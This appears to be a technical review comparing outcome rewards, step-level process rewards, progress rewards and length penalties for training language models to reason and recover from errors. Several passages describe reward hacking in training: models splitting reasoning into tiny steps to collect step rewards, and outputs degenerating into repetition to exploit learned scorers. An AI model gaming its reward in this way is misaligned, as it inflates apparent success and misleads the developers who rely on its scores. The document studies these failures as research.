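| Model | Starting model | After warm start | Process rewards | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

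The two Qwen comparisons are nearly tied. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the outcome reward's lead depends on three questions in the 40-question AMC 2023 set, and without that set the process rewards would be slightly ahead. The Llama result is more consistent, with the outcome reward ahead on six benchmarks and level on the seventh. Llama was also the weakest of the three models after the warm start, so its result counts against Ma and colleagues' suggestion that process rewards may suit weaker models, such as Qwen2-7B.

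The rewards did affect the checks differently. Process rewards raised verification accuracy, the share of all checks that were right, more than the outcome reward did. The outcome reward consistently improved two measures more closely tied to the final answer: the share of wrong attempts that the checks caught, and the share of approved attempts that were right. Ma and colleagues give no figures for these results, so the size of the differences is uncertain. They also name the model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B in one passage and Qwen2-7B in another.

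The format helps explain this pattern. Approving a wrong answer ends the trace and loses the reward, whereas after rejecting a right answer the model tries again and may well reach the same answer. The outcome reward therefore already encourages checking, especially catching errors. The process rewards treat both kinds of mistaken check as equally bad.

Verification accuracy is also a poor guide to whether checks are useful. A model whose attempts are right 80% of the time can score 80% by approving everything, but it will never correct an error. Ma and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they compared two styles of check for the warm start. Qwen2.5-Math-7B either solved the problem again and compared answers, or examined the first answer without solving the problem again. They chose the second style, which had lower verification accuracy (61.6% against 77.3%) but caught more of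 the wrong first answers (68.0% against 56.7%).

Reinforcement learning with either outcome or process rewards increased the share of wrong first answers that the model went on to correct, and reduced the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones. So an outcome reward can improve error recovery in a model that already knows how to check and retry. Both copies of the model had learned this format before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether process rewards would be better at teaching it from scratch.

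Ma and colleagues also tried an offline version of the training, which needs less compute because it reuses a fixed set of rollouts instead of generating new ones as the model changes. They say process rewards work better in this setting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did score higher with process rewards than with the outcome reward (61.6% against 61.2%), but Qwen2-7B scored lower (44.1% against 44.3%). Both gaps are too small to show which reward is better.

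### Why SCoRe added a bonus for improvement

In *S²R*, the model tries again only if it finds a problem when checking its own answer, whereas SCoRe always prompts it for a second attempt. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed SCoRe because models trained with an ordinary outcome reward seldom changed their first answer.

Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can earn a high reward on its second attempt either by learning to correct its first attempt or by making the first attempt as good as possible and then repeating it. Both work equally well on the training problems. Training probably favoured repetition because the quickest way for the starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to improve its second attempt was to stop changing its first. It solved 52.6% of the test problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second, because it changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%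 of problems and a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6%.

SCoRe countered this in two stages. The first stage rewarded the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model couldn't succeed just by improving its first answer. The second stage rewarded both attempts and added the bonus for improvement between them.

After this training, the model solved 60.0% of problems on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. It changed wrong answers to right ones on 5.8% of problems and right answers to wrong ones on 1.4%. The change in accuracy between attempts improved mostly because the model replaced fewer right answers with wrong ones. The share of wrong first answers that it corrected rose only from about 10% to about 15%.

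Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the bonus lowered second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 points to 62.6%, a difference of nine problems on a test of 500. Removing the first stage lowered it to 61.4%. A model trained to make only one attempt scored 61.8% on that attempt and 59.4% when asked for another. The full method therefore scored 2.6 points higher than ordinary single-attempt training, but it used a second attempt on every problem.

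SCoRe shows that an outcome reward can fail to teach correction when repeating an answer is safer than revising it, and that rewarding improvement can help. Such a bonus isn't always necessary, since Ma and colleagues' outcome-trained models learned to correct more of their errors without one.

### Adding scores for individual steps

S²R and SCoRe judge whole attempts against an answer key. To judge a single step inside an attempt, developers usually need a learned scorer (a PRM), and DeepSeek-AI gave three reasons for leaving one out of R1's training. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model in training will exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes extra resources. DeepSeek-AI accepted that PRMs are good at ranking finished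 answers, but concluded that their benefits didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

Later studies tried to avoid these problems, mostly by limiting what the scorer can influence. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trusted the scorer the most and added its rewards to every rollout. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, developed PROGRS, which compares the scores of wrong rollouts only with one another. A wrong rollout can then rank above other wrong ones, but wrong rollouts as a group gain nothing from the scorer.

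Other papers restricted the scorer further or did without one. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it only on wrong rollouts, to find the first error, and gave a reward of 0.5 to the text before that point. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used step scores only when every rollout for a problem had failed. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared each step with a worked solution instead of using a learned scorer, and rewarded the share of steps that matched.

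All five studies included a baseline trained on final answers alone. The table gives scores as percentages. The scores for Zhang and colleagues and for Rezaei Ravari and colleagues are simple averages of the benchmark results they report.

| Study | Model trained | Test | Outcome only | With step rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 53.8 | 63.7 | +10.0 |
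| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Six benchmarks | 30.7 | 35.6 | +4.9 |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six benchmarks | 42.6 | 42.1 | −0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six benchmarks | 43.7 | 49.7 | +6.0 |
| Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Six benchmarks | 63.0 | 65.4 | +2.4 |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Eight benchmarks | 33.7 | 35.4 | +1.7 |
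| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Eight benchmarks | 36.6 | 38.0 | +1.4 |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Eight benchmarks | 42.9 | 44.8 | +1.9 |

Seven of the eight differences favour step rewards. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter version of PROGRS, which on average did no better than the stronger of its two outcome-only baselines. It gained on MATH-500 but lost nine points on AMC 2023. PROGRS raised the smaller model's score on MATH-500 from 68.4% to 74.9%.

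The table also leans towards good results, because each row shows the method its paper proposed. Many other step rewards tested in the same papers did worse than rewarding the final answer alone. When Liu, Yu and colleagues mixed the average step score into the outcome reward, accuracy fell 1.4 to 3.1 points below the baseline on all three models. Gan and colleagues tried six other scorers in place of their own. Four lowered the average, and the other two raised it by no more than 0.3 points. The worst, trained only on human step labels, left the model at 59.0%, slightly below where it had started.

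Zhang and colleagues' step scorer added six points in their own study, but when Gan and colleagues tested an extended version of it, the model ended 1.9 points below the outcome-only baseline. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and training data, and Gan and colleagues applied the scores only when every rollout failed. They do show that a gain from step scores in one setup may not carry over to another.

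### DeepSeek's objections in practice

The problems that DeepSeek-AI predicted do occur. Liu, Yu and colleagues had the model label its reasoning "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and at first rewarded everything before the first wrong step. The model learned to split its work into many tiny steps, because dividing a large step that contains an error earns a reward for the pieces before the error, when the whole step would otherwise go unrewarded. The researchers largely fixed this by withholding the reward from the last stretch of text before the error.

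Exploitation was more severe when Zhang and colleagues trained models on step scores alone. With two existing kinds of scorer, the reward climbed quickly while the outputs filled with repetition and accuracy fell. These models averaged about 37%, compared with 43.7% for models trained on the outcome reward. Models trained with the team's own scorer avoided the collapse and reached 48.5%, without any checks of final answers during reinforcement learning. That counts against DeepSeek-AI's view that exploitation is inevitable, at least in training runs of this size.

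Scorers can also give high scores to well-written mistakes. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the largest possible value of a fraction in four positive variables. The model's solution set all four equal and got 3/4, but the correct answer is about 0.81. The argument was orderly, and the scorer gave it 0.736, above the 0.643 average for wrong solutions to that problem. PROGRS subtracts that average, which cuts the bonus to 0.093, though the mistake still gets more credit than the average wrong solution. Without the subtraction, accuracy on MATH-500 was 67.8%, a little below the outcome-only baseline.

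A reward for correct steps also contains information that an outcome reward lacks. Palandye and colleagues' process reward uses a full worked solution to every problem, whereas their outcome reward uses only the final number. Unsurprisingly, their model of half a billion parameters learned more from the process reward. The results from mixing the two rewards are harder to explain. Accuracy was 61.1% when the process reward made up 90% of the total, 57.4% when it made up half, and 49.3% when it made up 10%, which is below the 53.8% from the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflicted, but ordinary variation between training runs could also have caused the dip.

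### Do step rewards pay for recovery?

Most of the step rewards in the table pay for correct steps, and a model can earn them without ever recovering from an error. Some of them rule out recovery by design. Zhang and colleagues define *h*(*t*) as the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step *t*, given that it was sound until then, and the reward is

$$r_t = \log(1-h(t))$$

Zhang and colleagues' reward is close to zero for a sound step and strongly negative for an error. It can never be positive, and its definition assumes that reasoning can't reach the right answer once it has gone wrong. The progress reward in meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), by contrast, can rise again after a repair. Since Zhang and colleagues don't reward repairs, their six-point gain must come from something else, such as the model making fewer errors.

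Liu, Yu and colleagues don't reward repairs either. In a failed rollout, everything after the first error gets the lower credit, even a sensible check or a partial correction.

Palandye and colleagues' reward is less strict. Suppose the worked solution to the multiplication problem has three results: 340, 68 and 408. If a model writes 340, 58 and 398, one of its three steps matches. If it then writes the correct results, 68 and 408, three of its five steps match, and the reward rises from 0.33 to 0.6. But the reward also penalises traces more than one and a half times as long as the worked solution, and five steps would exceed that limit.

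Gan and colleagues are the exception, because they built recovery into their scorer. It estimates two probabilities for every step: *α_t*, that the step breaks reasoning that was sound, and *β_t*, that it repairs reasoning that contained an unresolved error. If *p_t* is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step *t*, then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

and *p_t* serves as the step's score. Suppose the slip in the multiplication has lowered *p* to 0.1. A correction with *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.85 raises it to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.86. If the scorer doesn't allow for repair, *β* is zero and the score stays at about 0.1, however good the correction.

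The scorer learns about repair largely from final answers, because its human step labels come from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, which contains almost no examples of recovery. When a solution seems to go wrong but still reaches the correct answer, training raises the repair probabilities of the steps between the apparent error and the answer. Final accuracy was 59.8% when the scorer was trained only on step labels, 61.6% when it was trained only on final answers, and 65.4% when it was trained on both.

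Gan and colleagues then fixed the repair probability at zero. Accuracy fell to 63.2%, almost the same as the 63.0% from the outcome reward alone. This result comes closest, among those on learned step scores here, to showing that rewarding recovery raises accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the scores apply only when every rollout has failed, and in those cases the outcome reward gives no credit for a good repair if a later step goes wrong.

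Two results weaken the case. The gain comes entirely from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%; on the other five benchmarks, the new method averaged 70.7% and the outcome reward 70.9%. Removing repair also made the scorer worse at other tasks, such as choosing between partial solutions during a search, so the model may have benefited from better scores in general.

The scorer's internal values are the other reason for doubt. Rearranging the equation shows that the previous score affects the next one only through the factor 1 − *α_t* − *β_t*, whose median was 0.09. At that median, raising the previous score from 0.1 to 0.9 would change the next by only 0.07. The scorer therefore usually rates the latest step almost independently of the previous score, and its output seldom reflects whether an earlier error remains unresolved.

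### When every rollout fails

Groups in which every rollout fails, and which therefore produce no update under an outcome reward, are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight rollouts will contain no success. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, describe what a step reward needs in order to help. Let *O* be the outcome reward, *Φ* the process score and *w* its weight. Within a group, the variance of the total reward is

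$$\mathrm{Var}(O+w\Phi)=\mathrm{Var}(O)+w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)+2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

When all rollouts fail, *O* is the same for each and only the middle term remains. The process score can then produce an update only if it differs between rollouts.

Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that failed rollouts differ in useful ways. Of 3,000 failed rollouts, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first third of the steps were correct. They also prove that on a reasoning tree with *H* layers and few correct paths, an outcome reward needs on the order of 2*ᴴ*/*H* samples, while their reward for correct beginnings needs on the order of *H*. With 20 layers, that means roughly 52,000 samples compared with 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result assumes a scorer that can locate the first error.

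Their experiment on real problems is less persuasive. On 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, the model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. However, it made 32 continuations from each beginning, which could give it about 1,000 extra tries per question. Even if the beginnings didn't help, a model with a 0.3% chance of success per try would have a 9% chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 tries and a 95% chance in 1,024.

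Li and Shi provide better evidence that rewarding partial progress can save training time. They gave a 4-billion-parameter agent a chain of file-editing tasks and required it to complete all of them. With the outcome reward, 65% of updates were empty because every rollout in the group had failed. Discarding such groups and sampling new ones reduced this to 54%, but required 5.6 times as many rollouts. Rewarding correct intermediate actions and penalising rule violations reduced it to 8%, with no extra sampling.

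In theorem proving, where a program can verify each step of a proof, rewarding progress brought a model of the same size to 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training instead of 7.0. The progress reward made learning faster and more reliable but didn't raise the final success rate, which reached 100% in nearly every run with or without it. An earlier single run had shown a much larger speed-up, but the effect reversed when Li and Shi repeated the run.

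Penalties alone lowered accuracy. When Li and Shi penalised failed proof steps without rewarding progress or success, the model ended up proving essentially nothing in all three runs. A model can avoid every such penalty by attempting nothing, so training only on penalties encourages it to give up. Rewarding repairs would at least give it an incentive to keep trying.

A process reward also can't reinforce something the model never does. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The agent never read the access file, so its success rate stayed at zero with every reward they tried. After a single demonstration, it learned to complete the task every time. Cai and colleagues' Sudoku models needed a warm start for the same reason.

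Li and Shi's test on software bugs comes closest to rewarding checking directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to repair real code, using hidden tests to decide whether each repair worked. The agent was too weak for the task and fixed essentially none of the bugs, so the outcome reward had nothing to reinforce. Rewarding partial progress, measured by the share of hidden tests passed, would not have helped, since a larger model passed none of the relevant tests in 156 rollouts on a similar set of bugs.

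They therefore rewarded the agent for running tests and making verifiable edits, and penalised it for repeating a command that had just failed and for editing without testing. With the outcome reward, the agent made about 1.5 productive actions per task throughout. In two runs with the process reward, this rose to 6.5 and 11.4, and the agent ran tests 7.6 and 12.9 times per task. Repeated errors and untested edits fell towards zero.

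Li and Shi acknowledge that some of this was bound to happen, because the training directly rewarded tests and edits. The agent did learn to check its work in a setting where the outcome reward changed nothing, but it still fixed essentially none of the bugs. A failing test can show that a repair is wrong, but the agent must still be able to write a better one. Li and Shi think that better habits might lead to solutions in a more capable model, but they haven't tested this.

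## Does paying for progress make recovery cheaper?

An outcome reward does not depend on how long a recovery takes, as long as the rollout stays within the length cap. A rollout that reaches 408 in a single line gets the same reward as one that reaches it after 6,000 tokens of false starts.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, argue that this wastes tokens on easy problems and lets models wander on hard ones until they reach the token limit. To look for this wandering, they had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, attempt 40 olympiad-style problems four times each. They split each trace into episodes, starting a new one wherever a step opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". After every fifth episode, they cut the trace, told the model that time was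 up, and sampled eight immediate answers.

Accuracy rose as the model kept thinking in traces of 6 to 10 episodes, but in traces of 41 to 45 episodes it often stayed flat and sometimes fell. Making the model answer several times at an earlier point and taking the majority vote was more accurate than letting it continue, so the model could have given a better answer from what it had already written.

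Long traces are a skewed sample, since a model usually reaches its 45th episode because the first 40 didn't settle the problem. This skew explains some of the flat accuracy, but not why voting on the same traces did better. The model had also learned only by imitating an outcome-trained model, so this is an indirect test of outcome rewards.

### A reward for each episode

Qu and colleagues' remedy, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds a progress reward to the outcome reward. Let *c* be the problem and the trace so far, *z_j* the next episode, and *μ* the model when it has to stop thinking and answer. If *J*(*μ* | *c*) is the probability that this forced answer is correct, the progress reward for the episode is

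$$r_{\text{prg}}(z_j;c) = J(\mu\mid c, z_j) - J(\mu\mid c)$$

Suppose a model's forced answers to a problem are right 30% of the time before it has done any thinking. It makes an error in the first episode, repairs it in the second and checks the result in the third:

| Episode | Success before | Success after | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Repair | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 |
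| Check | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 |

The repair gets the highest score, so this reward is recovery-aware, although it also rewards progress that repairs nothing. A further check that left the probability at 0.9 would score zero. The scores can be computed from forced answers and an answer key, so nobody has to judge whether a step is correct.

### Why the total ignores detours

The three rewards add up to 0.6, the last probability minus the first, because each probability in between is added once and subtracted once. A rollout that went from 0.3 to 0.9 in one episode would also total 0.6. Detours therefore don't affect the progress reward summed over a whole trace, just as they don't affect the outcome reward.

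Qu and colleagues began with cumulative regret, a measure that does reflect detours. It is the model's shortfall from the best achievable policy, added up over the episodes. Against a perfect solver, the trace in the table has a regret of 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2. A model that reached 0.9 in the first episode and stayed there for two more would have a regret of 0.3. Training can't minimise regret directly, because nobody knows the best achievable policy, so Qu and colleagues used progress as a substitute.

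Rewards that cancel in this way are an old tool of reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. They proved that a designer can safely add a difference in "potential", where the potential Φ is any function of the learner's state:

$$F(s,s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

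(With discounting, the first term is multiplied by the discount factor.) Such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that other added rewards will do the same. In a well-known failure, an agent learning to cycle to a goal received a bonus for getting closer and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. If the bonus had been based on a potential, each lap would have earned zero in total. Rewarding repairs without penalizing errors can similarly encourage a model to make errors on purpose so that it can repair them. The progress reward avoids this because an error loses as much reward as its repair later earns.

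The guarantee strictly requires the potential to end at the same value in every rollout. MRT's potential doesn't, but its final value tracks whether the answer is right, so the summed reward favours much the same behaviour as the outcome reward. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store value estimates, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. It can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is optimal.

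Pure shaping would therefore give a model no lasting reason to recover sooner. MRT departs from it by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,z)\big] + \alpha \sum_{j} \mathbb{E}_{\,c\sim\pi_{\text{old}},\; z_j\sim\pi}\big[r_{\text{prg}}(z_j;c)\big]$$

Here *r*(*x*, *z*) is the outcome reward for trace *z* on problem *x*, and *α* sets the weight of the progress term. An earlier version of the model, *π*_old, generates the prefix *c*, and the model in training, *π*, generates only the next episode. Each episode is scored on its progress from the end of the prefix and gets no credit for later episodes. In the example, the erroneous first episode gets −0.1, whereas a direct solution would have got +0.6. The later gains of 0.7 can't make up the difference because they are credited to other episodes. The terms therefore no longer cancel, and training favours early progress.

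The forced answer is just as important. Pang and Wang's increments use the probability that the model succeeds if it carries on thinking. Their average already equals the credit that an outcome reward provides, so adding them would mostly amplify the existing signal. A forced answer instead measures how well the model could do if it stopped now. The drawback is that an exploratory episode gets a negative progress reward if it leaves the model more confused for the moment, even when it makes a later breakthrough likely. Only the outcome term counts in that episode's favour.

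The experiments were cruder than the formula. In the reinforcement-learning version, Qu and colleagues cut an earlier model's trace after a random number of episodes and sampled new continuations from there. Half continued thinking and half answered at once, so the comparison favoured further thinking only where it did better than answering immediately. Each continuation received one combined reward, so an error and its repair within the same continuation still received the same credit. A second version built on STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces. It cut each trace at the point where the model was most accurate when forced to answer, and trained on what remained.

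### What MRT gained

Qu and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning version on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The table gives average percent accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | GRPO | MRT | GRPO with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 | – |

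They describe MRT's gain as two to three times that of outcome-only training. MRT gained 1.4 points against 0.5 for the first model, and 2.2 against 1.1 for the second. Because these gains are small, small changes in the scores would change the ratio a lot. Lowering GRPO's average for the first model by 0.3 points would raise the ratio to 7, and raising it by 0.3 points would bring the ratio below 2. The abstract of the conference version, *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning*, does not include the ratio.

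MRT scored about one point higher than GRPO on each model. It was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, which suggests a real advantage, but its 2.7-point lead on AIME 2024 for the first model amounts to less than one question out of 30. Both starting models had already been through reinforcement learning or learned from a model that had, so neither method had much room to improve them.

The token savings look larger. Qu and colleagues sampled several traces per problem, took a majority vote, and counted the tokens needed to reach a given accuracy. GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many as MRT, and the untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B needed about five times as many on AIME 2024. In the training curves, average trace length hovered around 5,000 tokens for both methods, with MRT only slightly below GRPO, so much of the saving probably comes from needing fewer traces per vote. A model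 that is slightly more accurate on each trace can match a weaker one with far fewer traces, because adding traces improves the vote by less and less.

Qu and colleagues also made the models think past their usual stopping point by appending "Wait" and similar phrases. The MRT version of DeepScaleR started from a higher accuracy but gained no more from the extra thinking than the other models did. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the STaR version made better use of the extra thinking than the models it was compared with for up to six extensions, but its accuracy dipped at eight.

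A separate experiment on Llama models tests recovery more directly. In each trace, the model made an attempt, named a faulty step, went back to an earlier step, and revised its attempt. In one training example, the model makes a mistake expanding a determinant in its third step, reaches −1, writes that this "seems off", and redoes the third step to get −1 − 3*i*. The base models seldom backtracked usefully, so Qu and colleagues first fine-tuned them on traces that returned to promising points in earlier attempts.

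The trained models then revised their answers repeatedly on AIME problems from 1989 to 2023, and the model trained with GRPO needed 1.6 times as many tokens as the one trained with MRT. This figure comes from a 3-billion-parameter model, which the paper introduces as Llama 3.1 but lists as Llama 3.2 in the training settings. With Llama 3.1 8B, the STaR version of MRT improved token efficiency by more than 30%. Backtracking episodes also raised the probability of success more after MRT than after GRPO. In this rigid format, at least, rewarding progress let models recover with fewer tokens.

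### Charging for length

A simpler way to discourage wandering reasoning is to penalize long responses. In Qu and colleagues' test, a length penalty shortened responses more than MRT did but lowered DeepScaleR's average accuracy from 54.5% to 50.8%. The largest drop was on AIME 2025, from 36.7% to 30.3%.

A common version gives a correct answer 1 − *γL*, where *L* is its length in tokens and *γ* is a small constant, and a wrong answer 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) attributes the loss of accuracy to two faults in such rewards, a diluted baseline for length and a mismatch between the penalty and the problem's difficulty. Under GRPO, the penalty can fall unevenly, as two small groups show. If *γ* is 0.0001, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.9 and one of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8.

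- On an easy problem, all four rollouts are correct, two at each length. The advantages are +1 for the short answers and −1 for the long ones.
- On a harder problem, one rollout of each length is correct and two are wrong. The advantages are about +1.1 and +0.9 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

On the harder problem, the zeros lower the average, so length hardly matters. On the easy problem, a correct answer with 1,000 extra tokens of checking gets an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong answer gets on the harder problem. If the model learns to check less in general, it will be less accurate on problems where checking helps.

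The penalty per token can also be too large. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of 0.005 per token. Within 50 steps, its average response on GSM8K shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward, which is accuracy minus the length penalty, still rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. Responses of 78 tokens also contain few redundant checks, so there was little to remove except the steps of the solution.

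In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier losses came from the training algorithm and that the form of the penalty matters much less. They use the simplest penalty available, which gives zero reward to any rollout longer than 4,000 tokens. The reward is otherwise an ordinary outcome reward, so within that limit a late recovery gets the same reward as a direct solution.

With standard GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen lost accuracy under this rule. Liu, Dong and colleagues then made three changes:

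- They scaled advantages over the whole batch of problems, because cutting off so many rollouts had made GRPO's scaling within each problem unstable.
- They raised the limit on how far one update may increase a token's probability. The old limit had mostly blocked updates to uncommon words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open new lines of reasoning.
- They discarded problems on which every rollout failed or every rollout succeeded. At the start of training, nearly half of the problems produced no reward at all, mainly because the responses were too long.

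With all three, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response shrank by 77%, from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, while its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 51.7% to 56.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 69%, and its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. These comparisons are with the starting models, so further training alone may explain some of the accuracy gain. More elaborate penalties in the same recipe changed the balance between length and accuracy but did not improve both.

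The shorter traces also contained fewer visible signs of reflection. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model used words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" 51 times per response, down from 207, while its accuracy stayed at about 55%. The number of steps fell almost in proportion, from 461 to 118, so these words were about as frequent per step as before. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflection only confirms an existing answer. These counts don't show whether the model repaired a larger share of its errors or made fewer of them.

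The recipe worked less well on a stronger model. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B lost 2.9 points on AIME 2024 while its responses shrank by 55%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the public training problems, which may be too easy for the model. They recovered the lost points by merging the largest changes from training back into the original model, and responses were still 46% shorter.

### Charging only the steps that don't help

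A length penalty applies to the whole trace, but progress scores can show which parts of it to shorten. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combine the two in a method called SWAP. They divide a trace into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, they read off the log-probability *ℓ_k* that the model assigns to the correct answer, which avoids sampling any forced answers. The progress reward for step *k* is

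$$\Delta_k = \max\big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\big)$$

A step earns a reward only if it takes the model beyond its previous best. A model that falls from 0.7 to 0.2 and climbs back to 0.7 gets no reward for the climb, so this method rewards recovery less than MRT does.

SWAP penalizes a correct trace when it is longer than the median correct trace for the same problem. The total penalty *P* is the fraction by which its length exceeds the median. SWAP divides *P* among the steps, giving the largest shares to those that helped least. Each step's share is proportional to exp(−*g_k*/*τ*), where *g_k* is the change in log-probability across the step and *τ* controls how uneven the shares are.

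In the earlier example, suppose the answer is a single token, *τ* is 1, and the trace is 50% longer than the median, so *P* is 0.5. The error receives 59% of the penalty, the check 30% and the repair 11%. With progress added, the step rewards are −0.29 for the error, +0.10 for the check and +0.79 for the repair. A second check that changed nothing would receive no progress reward and its own share of the penalty.

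Li, Li and colleagues removed the parts of this reward one at a time, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| Correct answer, length penalty on the whole trace | 48.6 | 4,251 |
| Step rewards only | 45.4 | 4,004 |
| Correct answer and progress, no length penalty | 52.5 | 5,726 |
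| Correct answer and progress, penalty spread evenly | 53.4 | 4,676 |
| Correct answer and progress, penalty weighted by step (SWAP) | 53.4 | 3,486 |

Adding a reward for progress to a length-penalised outcome reward raised accuracy by almost five points and token use by about 10%. Directing the penalty at unhelpful steps then cut token use by a quarter without reducing accuracy. Training on step rewards without the outcome reward gave worse results than no training.

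The advantage was much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model. SWAP averaged 66.8% with 4,072 tokens, and LASER-D, an outcome reward that adjusts its length target to the problem's difficulty, averaged 66.7% with 4,573. The starting model averaged 64.2% with 8,283 tokens, so LASER-D is another length-aware outcome reward that shortened traces without losing accuracy.

SWAP's experiments don't include DLER, but the two teams used the same starting models, the same collection of training problems and similar test settings. Their results on AIME 2024 were:

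| Model size | Method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | SWAP | 26.7 | 33.9 | 12,571 | 4,915 |
| 1.5B | DLER | 29.8 | 34.4 | 16,916 | 3,551 |
| 7B | SWAP | 52.3 | 56.5 | 10,579 | 5,744 |
| 7B | DLER | 55.4 | 55.6 | 13,241 | 3,230 |

The comparison is rough because the starting scores differ. SWAP improved accuracy more, and DLER ended with shorter traces. DLER relies only on final answers and a cutoff, so a model can use far fewer tokens without a progress reward. The case for progress rewards at this scale depends on accuracy and on whether the steps a cutoff removes would have helped on harder problems.

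Other papers on step-level methods also report savings. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) scores each step by how well the model performs from the intermediate state it leads to, and reports much less overthinking with accuracy preserved or slightly improved. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues combine the scores of a learned PRM into one reward that shrinks as the number of steps grows. If every step scored 0.8, a 10-step trace would receive a reward of 0.31 and a 40-step trace 0.21. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, and its average response shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. The size of that reduction is uncertain because the starting model's average is well above the paper's stated evaluation limit of about 8,000 tokens.

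### Progress towards a known solution

When a problem is so hard that forced answers are almost always wrong, every progress reward based on them is close to zero, so they help little. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) instead measures progress against a reference solution. A language model extracts the solution's intermediate results, and the model being trained receives a reward for each one it reaches. An error doesn't reduce the reward, since the results already reached still count, and going back to one of them adds nothing until it leads to a new one.

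These rewards add up to the number of results reached, so a failed attempt that reached three of four results would outscore a correct solution that took another route and matched only the last. Fu and colleagues therefore also count a result as reached once the model has reached everything that depends on it, so a correct final answer always earns the full reward. They prove that the best policies are then the same as under an outcome reward, provided that some policy solves the problem every time. If no policy does, the two rewards can favor different policies. For example, a policy that always reaches three results but never finishes would earn 3, while one that solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches nothing would average 2.

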